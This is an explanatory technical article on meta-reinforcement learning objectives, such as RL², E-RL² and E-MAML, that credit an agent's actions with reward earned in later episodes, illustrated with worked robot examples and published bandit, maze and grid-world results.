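# Meta-reinforcement learning objectives that credit actions with reward earned in later episodes

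## Episodes, trials and the reward an action is credited with

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for what follows, and a training procedure then adjusts it so that actions that led to more reward become more frequent. As Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, ordinary reinforcement learning produces a way of behaving in one task, while meta-reinforcement learning produces a learning procedure that ideally finds a good way of behaving in a new task within a few attempts. The initial training needs far more data than standard learning, and the resulting procedure may work badly on tasks unlike the ones in training.

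Reinforcement learning needs a rule for how far ahead to count the reward credited to an action. The usual rule counts reward only until the end of the current episode (one attempt at a task), so an agent gets no credit for using one episode to find out what would help it in the next. Since 2016, in methods such as RL², researchers have tried objectives (the quantities that training tries to increase) that count reward over a whole series of episodes. An agent can then gain more reward overall by exploring, or preparing in some other way, even if it gives up some reward in the current episode.

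### How an action earns credit

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing: for every state it might be in, a probability for each action open to it. In the systems that matter here a neural network computes these probabilities, and training changes the network's weights. An episode is one run of the agent in an environment, from a start state to termination. The return is the sum of the rewards in the episode, usually with a discount:

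$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

Here $\tau$ is the episode, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. When $\gamma=1$, the return is the sum of the rewards.

Take a robot that searches the same building on two successive days and earns one point for every lost object it finds. Each day is an episode. On the first day the robot can start searching at once, or it can use part of the day to map the building and search in what time is left. Some invented numbers:

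| Choice on the first day | Reward on day 1 | Reward on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Search at once | 6 | 6 |
| Map the building | 4 | 9 |

How does training turn these rewards into a change of behaviour? The standard answer is the policy gradient, which OpenAI's *Intro to Policy Optimization*, a tutorial, derives step by step. The agent runs for a number of episodes with its present policy. For each action it took, the training program computes the direction in which to move the weights so that the logarithm of that action's probability rises. It then moves the weights that way, by an amount proportional to the credit $C$, the return that the update attributes to the action:

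$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,C\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is the weights, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. Stanford's *Policy Gradients* (2026), a set of course slides, compares the update to imitation learning. The agent copies its own past behaviour, and copies more strongly the behaviour that came with more reward.

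Suppose that a single weight $\theta$ sets the robot's probability $p$ of mapping on the first day, through $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. A day of mapping credited with $C$ then moves $\theta$ up by $\alpha(1-p)C$, and a day of searching credited with $C$ moves it down by $\alpha pC$. Suppose also that the robot starts at $p=1/2$ and that the credit is the first day's reward alone. Mapping has credit 4 and moves $\theta$ up by $2\alpha$, while searching has credit 6 and moves it down by $3\alpha$. The update reinforces both choices because both earned reward, but it reinforces searching more. On average $\theta$ falls by $\alpha/2$ per update, and over many updates the robot stops mapping.

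Practitioners usually first subtract a baseline, such as the average return, from the credit. According to Stanford's slides, subtracting a constant leaves the expected update unchanged and can make it less noisy. The average here is 5, so mapping gets a credit of −1 and searching gets +1, and either choice now moves $\theta$ down by $\alpha/2$. (An action's credit minus the average from that state is called its advantage.) The expected update therefore depends only on the differences in credit between the available actions.

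### Why credit stops at the end of an episode

The simplest version of the update credits each action with the reward of its whole episode, including reward that came before the action. An action can't affect earlier reward, and OpenAI's tutorial shows that dropping this reward leaves the expected update unchanged, because its contributions average to zero and only add noise in a finite sample. *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations* (Siboni, 2026) explains why these terms disappear by writing the objective as a sum over time steps. The expected reward at a given step depends only on events up to that step, so its gradient contains no terms for later actions.

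In ordinary training, rewards from other episodes are as irrelevant to an action as past rewards. The environment resets at the start of each episode, and nothing the agent did in one episode affects another, so including other episodes' rewards would add noise but no information. Implementations routinely leave them out. In OpenAI's sample code, when an episode ends, the program assigns that episode's total reward to each of its actions, then empties its list of rewards before the next episode starts. This loses nothing as long as the episodes are independent.

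If the robot keeps its map overnight, its two days are not independent, and the three extra objects on the second day result from the mapping on the first. But the program has emptied its list by then, so it credits all nine of the second day's points to that day's actions. Mapping still has a credit of 4 against 6 for searching, and $\theta$ still falls. The update to the first day's choice would be the same even if the map added a hundred objects on the second day.

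An action's credit can always exclude rewards earned before the action. It can also exclude rewards earned after the episode ends if nothing carries over to later episodes, but otherwise excluding them changes which policy training produces.

### Trials, and learning at two speeds

Objectives that count reward from later episodes need a unit longer than the episode. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) defines a trial as a series of episodes in one fixed environment. The training program draws a new environment from some collection for each trial, and the agent returns to a start state for each episode within the trial. In the example, the building stays the same for both days of a trial, and the next trial takes place in another building. Because the building changes from trial to trial, training can't simply store one floor plan in the weights, and the agent does well only by finding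 out which building it is in.

The unit has several names. Beck and colleagues also use "lifetime". *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models to play games and carry out household and shopping tasks, uses the term "meta-episode", which can be a series of games against the same opponent.

Within a trial the agent must have some way of carrying things forward. Whatever one episode leaves behind for the next is the persistent state, and it takes different forms:

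- In RL² it is the internal activations of a recurrent neural network, a network that feeds its own state back into itself at every step. Duan and colleagues keep these activations from one episode to the next and wipe them between trials. The network also receives its past actions, its past rewards and a signal that an episode has ended.
- Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, keep text. After each episode the language model writes a reflection on the attempt, and both the record of the attempt and the reflection stand in its context, the text it reads before acting, when the next episode begins.
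- In MAML, a method that Beck and colleagues treat as one of the two canonical examples, the weights themselves change during the trial, by a small gradient step on the data from the first episodes.

Files on a disk, or tools that the agent has built for itself, can serve the same purpose.

Two kinds of learning therefore happen at once. The inner loop is the agent's adaptation within a trial, such as the robot learning about a building. The outer loop is the training that adjusts the agent's weights over many trials so that it adapts better within each one. In RL² and in language-model agents, the inner loop doesn't change the weights, and the agent holds everything it learns about the current environment in its activations or context. The outer loop can use a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, as Duan and colleagues did.

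Jiang and colleagues compare ordinary reinforcement learning baselines with their own method, LaMer, using the same budget of 24 episodes per task for each update. The baselines sample 24 independent episodes. LaMer samples 8 trials of up to three episodes and conditions each episode after the first on the earlier ones in its trial.

Beck and colleagues also treat the whole trial as a single long episode in a larger environment, where the agent cannot directly observe part of the state, namely which building it is in. Crediting actions with reward from later episodes is then ordinary reinforcement learning with a longer horizon. This view is mathematically convenient, and it makes clear that designers choose where an episode ends and, separately, whether credit should stop there.

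### A general formula for credit

Let a trial have $N$ episodes, and consider an action at step $t$ of episode $n$. Write $g_t^{(n)}$ for the return from that step to the end of episode $n$, and $g^{(m)}$ for the whole return of a later episode $m$. The credit of the action is

$$C_t^{(n)}=w_{n,n}\,g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m=n+1}^{N}w_{n,m}\,g^{(m)}$$

where the weight $w_{n,m}$ fixes how much a point of reward in episode $m$ counts for an action in episode $n$. Jiang and colleagues use this form with a weight of 1 on the action's own episode and smaller weights on later ones. The own-episode weight needs to be adjustable too, because Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, set the reward of the first episodes to zero when they compute returns. Beck and colleagues cover both cases with one number, the index of the first episode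 in a trial whose return counts.

The ordinary per-episode objective has $w_{n,n}=1$ and $w_{n,m}=0$ for every later episode $m$. A cross-episode objective puts a positive weight on at least one later episode. These weights are the only difference in how the cross-episode objectives in the literature, from RL² to the recent ones for language models, assign credit.

If the robot's first day has weight 1 and its second has weight $w$, mapping is credited with $4+9w$ and searching at once with $6+6w$. Mapping gets more credit when $w>2/3$. At $w=1$ the credits are 13 and 12, and the average update at $p=1/2$ raises $\theta$ by $\alpha/4$, whereas before it lowered $\theta$ by $\alpha/2$. In general, with full weight on the present episode, a preparatory action that earns $c$ less than its alternative now and $b$ more later gets more credit when $wb>c$.

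Training rewards preparation only if the persistent state carries its benefit into later episodes and the weights credit the resulting reward to the earlier action. If someone erased the robot's memory overnight, it would find six objects on the second day whatever it did on the first. The credits for its two first-day choices would be $4+6w$ and $6+6w$, so the second day's reward would not affect the comparison between them.

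The formula's sum over later episodes does not depend on $t$, so every action in the first episode gets the same credit for later reward. If the robot maps the building on the first day but also spends ten minutes stuck behind a door, the mapping and the delay both get full credit for the second day's nine objects. Separating the useful action from the useless one requires averaging over many trials, some with the delay and some without.

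### Per-episode myopia

Per-episode myopia means that training gives an agent no incentive to give up reward in the current episode for reward in a later one. It describes which behaviour the training updates reinforce and implies nothing about the trained model's goals.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study learning systems that alter their own future inputs. They call an incentive present when the behaviour would increase performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, with enough capacity and training, would come to act on it more often than chance, and hidden if not. The robot's incentive to map is present, since 13 points are more than 12, and the per-episode weights are a means of hiding it. The weights may not hide it reliably, because Krueger and colleagues report that making a learner myopic is harder in practice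 than it looks. Their own myopic learners are more short-sighted than the robot, because they count only the reward of the current time step. They add that hiding an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit the behaviour. A robot under per-episode training may still map the building now and then, by chance or because on some days mapping gains back by evening at least as many points as it loses.

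## Counting all the reward in a trial: RL-squared

The most direct way to credit the robot for its map is to add up the reward from both days. RL² does this by training a network to maximize the total reward of a whole trial. Duan and colleagues described the method in 2016. In the same year, *Learning to reinforcement learn*, by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind, presented nearly the same method, developed in parallel. "Squared" refers to the two loops, in which a slow reinforcement learning algorithm produces a fast one.

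### The training loop

At the start of each trial of $N$ episodes, the training program draws a new environment and clears the recurrent network's hidden state, the activations that persist between episodes within a trial. At every step the network receives the current state, its last action, the resulting reward, and a termination flag, which is 1 if an episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. From these inputs and its hidden state, it computes a new hidden state and a probability for each action, and the program samples an action.

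The termination flag lets the network distinguish a reset from an ordinary move. Without it, the jump back to the start would look like a consequence of the last action. Duan and colleagues also tried networks that wiped part of their hidden state after every episode and found no improvement.

After a batch of trials, the outer loop adjusts the weights to increase

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{NT-1}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

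where each episode has $T$ steps, $t$ goes on counting across the episode boundaries, and the average runs over environments and over the chances within each trial. This is a cumulative objective, meaning one that adds up the returns of all the episodes in a trial. With $\gamma=1$ every weight $w_{n,m}$ in the general credit formula equals 1, and mapping earns the robot more credit than searching at once.

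When $\gamma$ is below 1, discounting continues across episodes, so a later episode counts for less the more steps lie in between. Duan and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 per step in all their experiments. Suppose the robot receives each day's reward in one lump at the end of the day. The second day then counts $0.99^T$ times as much as the first. Training favours mapping only if this weight is above 2/3, which requires a day of 40 steps or fewer. Even a discount close to 1 can therefore remove the incentive to prepare when episodes are long.

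For the outer loop, Duan and colleagues used Trust Region Policy Optimization, a policy gradient method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. They used a second recurrent network as the baseline.

### Why the network has to learn within a trial

Because the environment changes from trial to trial, a network that ignored its history would earn only the average reward of one fixed policy. To do better, it has to base its actions on past states, actions and rewards, which it can store in its hidden state. This argument holds only if different environments call for different behaviour. If one strategy were best everywhere, training could store it in the weights and the network would not need its history.

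Bandit problems are the simplest case. A bandit is a set of slot-machine arms, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability, and the agent has a fixed number of pulls in which to collect as much as it can. Each pull is a one-step episode. A per-episode objective would credit a pull only with its own payout, so an agent trained that way would gain nothing from trying an arm to see how good it is. An ideal player needs to remember only the number of successes and failures on each arm. A network that does well on new bandits must keep something equivalent to these counts in its hidden state, and it learns about each bandit by updating them.

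When Wang and colleagues removed only the reward input, performance fell to chance on all their bandit tasks. They also showed that the learned procedure can be quite different from the algorithm that trained it. In one experiment the payout probabilities drifted slowly in some trials and quickly in others, and the network had no signal for which kind of trial it was in. The trained network adapted faster in the trials where they drifted quickly, and it did better than a standard learning rule with the best fixed learning rate. In another experiment, modelled on a classic study of monkeys, the network repeatedly chose between two unfamiliar images, one of which always carried the reward. From the second choice onwards, a trained network always picked the rewarded image, whichever one it had tried first.

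The network learns behavior suited to its training environments. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on two-armed bandits in which one arm was always good when the other was bad, so each pull gave information about both. These networks did better on such bandits than networks trained on independent arms, but worse on bandits with independent arms.

### A trial as one long episode

Beck and colleagues treat a trial as one long episode in which the identity of the environment is the hidden part of the state. The agent sees its state within the environment, its last action and its last reward, and the end of an ordinary episode is a move to a new start state. This larger problem is a partially observable Markov decision process. Duan and colleagues trace the reduction to the Soviet control theorist Feldbaum, who in 1960 studied controllers that must steer a system while learning about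 it. He noted that dynamic programming could solve such problems in principle but was usually impractical.

The problem has an equivalent form that makes the worth of exploration explicit. Replace the hidden identity by the agent's belief $b$, the probability it should assign to each possible environment given what it has seen. State and belief together contain everything relevant to the next decision, and the result is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Without discounting, the best achievable expected reward with $k$ steps left is

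$$V_k(s,b)=\max_a\Big\{\mathbb{E}_b[r\mid s,a]+\mathbb{E}_b\big[V_{k-1}(s',b')\mid s,a\big]\Big\}$$

where $s'$ and $b'$ are the next state and the updated belief, and $V_0=0$. The first term is the immediate reward of an action. Information comes in through the second term, because an action that sharpens the belief makes better choices possible later. The formula contains no separate bonus for exploring.

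Suppose the robot has two days, can search only one wing of the building each day, and finds at most one object per day. The east wing yields an object with probability 0.55 in every building. The west wing yields one with probability 0.9 in half of the buildings and 0.1 in the other half.

| First day | Expected finds, day 1 | Expected finds, day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| East wing | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
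| West wing | 0.50 | 0.685 | 1.185 |

The second-day figure for the west wing comes from Bayes' rule. If the robot finds something there, the probability that the wing is a rich one rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second search there yields 0.82 on average. If it finds nothing, it does better to go east, which yields 0.55 on average. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the second-day average is 0.685. Compared with going east on both days, exploring therefore yields 0.05 less on the first day and 0.135 more on the second.

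Searching the west wing first would only lose reward if just one building in ten had a rich west wing. The search would succeed with probability 0.18, and even after a success the wing would be rich only with probability 0.5. A second search there would yield 0.5 on average, less than the 0.55 of the east wing, so the robot would search east next whatever it found in the west. How much the cumulative objective rewards exploration thus depends on the mix of training environments, the number of episodes left and the discount.

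A policy that attains the maximum in the formula is Bayes-optimal. Computing one directly requires an explicit probability distribution over environments and is feasible only in simple cases, whereas RL² only needs to sample environments and interact with them. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), the learned algorithm approximates the Bayes-optimal policy if the network is expressive enough and training finds the global optimum. However, training large networks by policy gradient doesn't guarantee finding the global optimum.

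On small problems the theory holds up well. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on trials of 20 steps, using ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal solution. The trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the optimal agents. Runs that started from different random weights differed early in training and then converged on the same behaviour, which supports the theoretical claim that the Bayes-optimal policy is a fixed point of the training. Mikulik and colleagues also fitted a map from the optimal agent's memory states to the network's and back, and found that each could approximately simulate the other. This evidence is weaker than the match in behaviour, because the states of an untrained network often fitted about as well.

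### Bandits with up to 50 arms

Duan and colleagues also tested much larger bandits. They drew each arm's payout probability uniformly between 0 and 1, trained networks for 5, 10 or 50 arms and 10, 100 or 500 pulls, and measured the total reward on 1000 bandits for each combination. The most demanding comparison was the Gittins index, which scores each arm from its record so far and pulls the one with the highest score. It is Bayes-optimal when the pulls go on forever and the reward is discounted. UCB1, another standard method, adds a bonus to the estimated payout of arms that the agent has seldom tried. Duan and colleagues ran a separate search to tune the rival methods for each setting.

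| Pulls | Arms | Random | Gittins index | UCB1 | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 457.6 | 438.9 |

With 10 or 100 pulls, RL² matched the hand-designed methods and sometimes beat them slightly. Most published algorithms aim to perform well in the very long run, which leaves some room for improvement when there are few pulls. With 500 pulls, RL² fell behind, and with 50 arms the shortfall was 24.8 points. In that setting, RL² covered about 88% of the gap between random play and the Gittins index.

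To find the cause, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network by supervised learning to copy the choices of the Gittins method. The copy performed as well as the original, so the network could represent a good strategy and carry it out over 500 pulls, but reinforcement learning had failed to find one. Duan and colleagues concluded that a better outer-loop algorithm would help, and later work gives this some support. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) reports that RL² does better with Proximal Policy Optimization, a newer policy gradient method than the one Duan and colleagues used.

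The discount may also explain the result, though Duan and colleagues did not test this. They measured total reward without a discount but trained with a discount of 0.99 per pull. Under that discount, 500 pulls carry the same total weight as about 99 undiscounted ones, so training credited an early exploratory pull with much less than it was worth on the test. Copying the Gittins method avoids both the reinforcement learning algorithm and its discount, so its success can't show which of them caused the problem. The settings for estimating credit may also have mattered. In the bandit experiments, an action's credit for rewards more than a few pulls later came almost entirely from the baseline network's predictions, so any error in those predictions became an error in the credit.

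In these bandits, the arm that looks best is often worth trying anyway, so it can be hard to tell whether an agent is giving up reward to learn. Wang and colleagues built a bandit that makes the sacrifice clear, with eleven arms and five pulls per trial. Nine arms gave a reward of 1 and one arm gave 5, and the position of the best arm changed from trial to trial. The last arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and its reward encoded the position of the best arm. On the first pull, this informative arm gave 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for an arm picked at random from the other ten. An agent that pulls the informative arm once and then the best arm four times earns 20.55 in expectation. Searching the other arms one by one until it finds the best one earns 11.

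The trained network pulled the informative arm first, then pulled the arm that gave a reward of 5 for the rest of the trial. Thompson sampling, a widely used method that draws a guess about the arms from its current beliefs and acts on it, never used the informative arm, although Wang and colleagues gave it the correct prior. Instead, it searched for the high-reward arm among the others. This is the clearest case in either paper of a network learning to accept a lower reward now for a higher one later. The task made this easier, though, because trials were five pulls long and the informative arm was always in the same position, so the network could learn where to look during training and store that in its weights.

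On a plain two-armed bandit with 100 pulls, Wang and colleagues' networks beat Thompson sampling and UCB but did less well than the Gittins index. These networks used the five best of 100 settings of the learning rate and discount. Mikulik and colleagues found a near-perfect match at 20 steps, while Duan and colleagues found a shortfall at 500 pulls. Together, these results suggest that the outer loop finds the Bayes-optimal policy when trials are short and gets further from it as they get longer.

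### Random environments and mazes

Duan and colleagues' second set of experiments used environments that had 10 states, 5 actions, and randomly drawn transitions and average rewards. Each episode lasted 10 steps. The table gives the total reward of a trial, alongside that of the best hand-designed method for each trial length.

| Episodes in the trial | Best hand-designed method | RL² |
|---|---|---|
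| 10 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| 25 | 427.8 | 445.7 |
| 50 | 930.7 | 936.1 |
| 75 | 1449.2 | 1428.8 |
| 100 | 1973.9 | 1913.7 |

RL² was 4% ahead at 10 episodes and 3% behind at 100. Duan and colleagues attribute the early lead to exploring less. Ten episodes provide 100 observations for 50 combinations of state and action, too few to learn the environment well, and a network trained for exactly that length can settle early on a good enough policy. The cumulative objective favors exploration only when it increases reward within the trial, and here stopping sooner than the standard algorithms did earned more reward. For the long trials, they again point to the outer loop, whose task gets harder as trials grow. The discount could contribute here too, because 100 episodes are 1000 steps and a discount of 0.99 gives reward much weight over only about 100.

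The last experiment was visual navigation. The agent saw images from inside a randomly generated maze and had to reach a target, which stayed in the same place for the whole trial. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 for every step and 0.001 for hitting a wall. Duan and colleagues trained on two-episode trials in 1000 mazes of 5 by 5 cells and tested on 1000 others. They also tested the same networks on mazes of 9 by 9 cells and for up to five episodes, neither of which had occurred in training.

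| Episode | Steps to the target, small mazes | Steps to the target, large mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 180.1 |
| 2 | 39.1 | 151.8 |
| 3 | 42.6 | 169.3 |
| 4 | 43.5 | 162.3 |
| 5 | 43.9 | 169.3 |

The averages cover only successful episodes, which made up over 99% of episodes in small mazes and over 95% in large ones. Paths in the second episode were 25% shorter than in the first in small mazes and 16% shorter in large ones. The second path was no longer than the first in 91.7% of small mazes and 71.4% of large ones. These percentages do not directly measure how often the agent reused what it had found, because a second path can be short by luck and ties count as improvement. In the individual runs that Duan and colleagues examined, the agent usually went straight back to the target, but occasionally it forgot where the target was and explored again. The figures come from the best of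 several training runs, and performance varied greatly between runs that differed only in their starting weights.

The maze is limited evidence for the effect of crediting exploration. An agent that wants to reach the target quickly has to look for it in the first episode anyway, so it loses little reward by exploring. The second episode mainly tests memory. RL² also makes two changes to ordinary training at once: it keeps the hidden state between episodes and it credits actions with later episodes' reward. With the first change alone, training would still reward the agent in the second episode for going to a target it remembered, and some of the shortening could come from that. Duan and colleagues did not test the two changes separately. Wang and colleagues' informative arm is better evidence for the effect of credit, because no rule that counts only the present pull would favour an arm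 that yields 0.55 over one that yields 1.4.

### What the method led to

These results date from 2016, and researchers have since used RL² mostly as a baseline and a starting point. Beck and colleagues class it as a black-box method, meaning that a general neural network represents the whole inner loop. They contrast such methods with MAML, which adapts by gradient steps. Estimating a gradient takes at least one full episode and usually several, so a MAML robot in a kitchen might touch a hot stove repeatedly before its behaviour changed. A black-box robot can change its behaviour on the next step. But if it never saw a stove in training, it will probably not learn to use one, whereas the MAML robot can keep improving through gradient steps, given enough data.

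Not every comparison has had that result. Hoppmann and Scholz report a simulated running task with conditions outside the training range, in which RL² scored around −150 almost from the start and MAML scored no better than −400. They could not determine the reason. They also report that RL² performed poorly in the long run on several locomotion benchmarks and on Meta-World, a set of robot manipulation tasks, improving a little early in training and then hardly at all.

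Later methods changed parts of RL². VariBAD, which Hoppmann and Scholz treat as the next landmark, trains part of the network to predict the environment's rewards and transitions, so that its memory becomes an explicit estimate of which environment the agent is in. The policy then acts on that estimate, much as in the Bayes-adaptive formula. On a goal-search task in a small grid world, VariBAD earned around twice as much reward as RL² over the first five million training steps. Other researchers replaced the recurrent network with attention, which looks up relevant past moments directly. Beck and colleagues find that attention seems to help on unfamiliar tasks, but it needs more computation as the history grows, while a recurrent network's computation per step stays constant. LaMer and MAGE apply the RL² idea to language models.

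DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), is the largest system in the line that Hoppmann and Scholz trace. AdA combines a transformer (a network built on attention) with a learned model that predicts future rewards. Hoppmann and Scholz see the learned model as a response to the trouble transformers still have connecting a reward to an action taken long before it. Training the outer loop was still difficult at this scale. When trained from scratch, a network of 256 million parameters did worse than one of 23 million. The larger network did better only when an already trained smaller network guided it early in training.

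The researchers compared AdA with human players on 30 hand-written tasks it had not seen in training. Both improved at a similar pace over repeated attempts. When AdA had a single attempt, it matched an agent trained only on single attempts, so training for several attempts had not reduced its single-attempt performance. By the eighth attempt, it performed almost as well as an agent whose weights had received further training.

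## Counting only the reward of later episodes: E-RL-squared and E-MAML

RL² maximizes the total reward in a trial, so exploring helps only if later episodes gain more reward than the first one loses. Stadie and colleagues argued that training can drop this condition, because an agent that is still learning about its environment doesn't need to earn as much reward as possible and can instead collect the data that will best help it adapt. They changed RL² and MAML accordingly and called the results E-RL² and E-MAML. Both use a later-episodes-only objective, which leaves out the reward from the first episode or episodes and credits the agent's actions there with the reward earned later.

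### Setting the early rewards to zero

E-RL² keeps the recurrent network of RL² and its inputs. In each environment the agent runs $k$ episodes, the first $p$ for exploring and the rest for exploiting. The network receives its rewards in all $k$ episodes, and it needs them, because they are often the best evidence of which environment it is in. The difference comes afterwards, when the training program computes the return for step $i$ of the trial:

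$$R(x_i)=\sum_{j=i}^{T}\gamma^{j}\,r_j\,\chi_E(x_j)$$

Here $T$ is the last step of the trial, and the indicator $\chi_E(x_j)$ is 0 if step $j$ belongs to an exploring episode and 1 if it belongs to an exploiting one. In the general credit formula, reward from the first $p$ episodes has weight 0, even for actions in the same episode, and reward from every later episode has weight 1, apart from the discount.

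Suppose that the robot now works in the same building for three days, with one exploring day ($p=1$) and no discount. It also has a third option on the first day, which is to force open every locked door. This costs 8 points in damage but reveals more of the building than mapping does. The numbers are invented again:

| Choice on day 1 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Credit in RL² | Credit in E-RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
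| Search at once | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Map the building | 4 | 9 | 9 | 22 | 18 |
| Force the doors | −8 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 20 |

Mapping scores highest under RL² and forcing the doors scores lowest. E-RL² favours forcing the doors, which finds one more object than mapping on each later day but loses 12 more points on the first. RL² already credits the first day's choice with everything found on the second and third days, so E-RL² adds no credit for exploring. It only removes the first day's reward from the comparison.

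Removing that reward also changes the effect of the discount. In RL², the discount can make mapping worse than searching at once when days are long, because it shrinks the second day's gain more than the first day's loss. In E-RL², it shrinks the credit for every first-day choice by the same factor, so mapping stays ahead however long the day is. The credits do become small, which slows learning.

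The formula gives every action in the exploring episodes the same return, since all the terms before the first exploiting episode are zero. If the robot got stuck behind a door for ten minutes, RL² would slightly lower the credit for getting stuck because the robot found fewer objects that day. E-RL² lowers that credit only if the delay makes the map worse.

### MAML, and the data it learns from

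Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017, searches for starting weights $\theta$ from which one gradient step is enough to adapt to a new environment. The agent first runs in the environment with weights $\theta$. One ordinary policy gradient step on these pre-update episodes gives adapted weights $\theta'$, and the agent runs again with $\theta'$. Over many environments, the outer loop moves $\theta$ in the direction that would have raised the return of the second, post-update run. In the simplest case that Beck and colleagues describe, a trial has one episode before the step and one after it, and only the second counts towards the objective.

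The starting weights therefore affect the second run in two ways. The gradient step starts from them, and they determine the behaviour that produces the data for that step. If a robot stays in the entrance hall, no gradient step on its data could teach it much about the rest of the building. Stadie and colleagues noticed that the usual way of differentiating the objective covers only the first effect, so the outer loop gets no signal about whether the pre-update episodes were informative.

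### Deriving the two terms of E-MAML

To include the second effect, write the dependence on the data into the objective. Let $\bar\tau$ be a pre-update episode and $\tau$ a post-update episode, with return $R(\tau)$. Let $U(\theta,\bar\tau)$ be the weights after a gradient step on $\bar\tau$, and write $\pi_\theta(\bar\tau)$ for the probability that an agent with weights $\theta$ produces the episode $\bar\tau$. The expected post-update return is

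$$J(\theta)=\int\pi_\theta(\bar\tau)\left[\int\pi_{U(\theta,\bar\tau)}(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,d\tau\right]d\bar\tau$$

The double integral averages over every first episode that might happen and every second episode that might follow it. Since $\theta$ appears in both probabilities, the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\iint R(\tau)\Big[\pi_\theta(\bar\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi_{U(\theta,\bar\tau)}(\tau)+\pi_{U(\theta,\bar\tau)}(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(\bar\tau)\Big]d\bar\tau\,d\tau$$

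The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting this turns both integrals into averages, which the program can estimate by running the agent:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{U(\theta,\bar\tau)}(\tau)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\bar\tau)\big]$$

The first term, the original MAML update, holds the pre-update episode fixed and shifts $\theta$ so that the gradient step ends at better weights. The second term has the same form as the ordinary policy gradient, with a credit of $C=R(\tau)$, so it raises the probability of the first episode's actions when the second episode's return is high. The first episode's own return, $R(\bar\tau)$, helps determine the gradient step but is not part of the credit.

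In the robot's original two-day example, if one gradient step can store what the robot learned from mapping as well as its memory did, the second term credits mapping with 9 and searching immediately with 6. When the robot maps with probability one half, the average update raises its single weight by 0.75 times the outer loop's step size. The cumulative objective raised the weight by 0.25 times the step size, and the per-episode objective lowered it by 0.5 times the step size.

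Stadie and colleagues also describe a coefficient $\lambda$ on the second term. Varying it moves the objective gradually between MAML and E-MAML. They point out that the term matters most when the agent takes only one gradient step per environment, because the starting policy then has to do all the exploring. With several steps, the updates can change how the agent explores.

### Krazy World and the mazes

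Stadie and colleagues built a grid world, Krazy World, in which an agent must learn how its surroundings work before it can score well. A goal square gives a reward of 1 without ending the episode, and a world can have several goals. Other squares kill the agent, slide it across ice, teleport it, block its way until it finds a key, or refill the energy it needs to move. The colours marking each type of square change from world to world, and the controls can change too, so the command for "down" may move the agent up. The agent sees only the three-by-three block of squares around it. Stadie and colleagues also trained Q-learning for 5 million steps on each test world, and it reached a mean score of 1.2, while people scored 2.7.

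The second test used mazes of 20 by 20 squares, with a random starting square and a penalty for hitting walls. In both tests, the training program collected data from 32 training environments, updated the weights and then measured the agent on 64 held-out environments. MAML and E-MAML took one gradient step in each test environment before being scored. RL² and E-RL² ran three exploratory episodes and were scored on the fourth and fifth. Stadie and colleagues repeated the procedure 64 times, drawing the training settings at random from fixed ranges each time, and averaged the results.

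| Method | Krazy World | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| E-RL² | Best final score; overtook E-MAML at about 14 million steps | Solved many of the mazes |
| E-MAML | Steepest gains in the first 10 million steps | Solved mazes occasionally |
| MAML | Final score close to E-MAML's, but reached much later | Worst final score |
| RL² | Poor score, with very high variance | Solved mazes occasionally |

The two recurrent methods did better than the two gradient-based ones in the mazes. Stadie and colleagues attribute this to memory, since remembering the layout helps in a maze and a recurrent network can do this directly. But the recurrent methods were behind at the start of training because they took much longer to learn to avoid the walls.

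Stadie and colleagues inspected RL²'s runs to find out why it did so badly in Krazy World, and found that the agent consistently reached one goal square and then stopped exploring. They also measured the fraction of square types each agent visited, how often it died on a death square, and how many goals it reached. E-MAML was the most thorough at trying every type of square, and RL² tended to reach fewer goals. These measures are more direct evidence of exploration than the scores, since a higher score can also come from better use of the same information.

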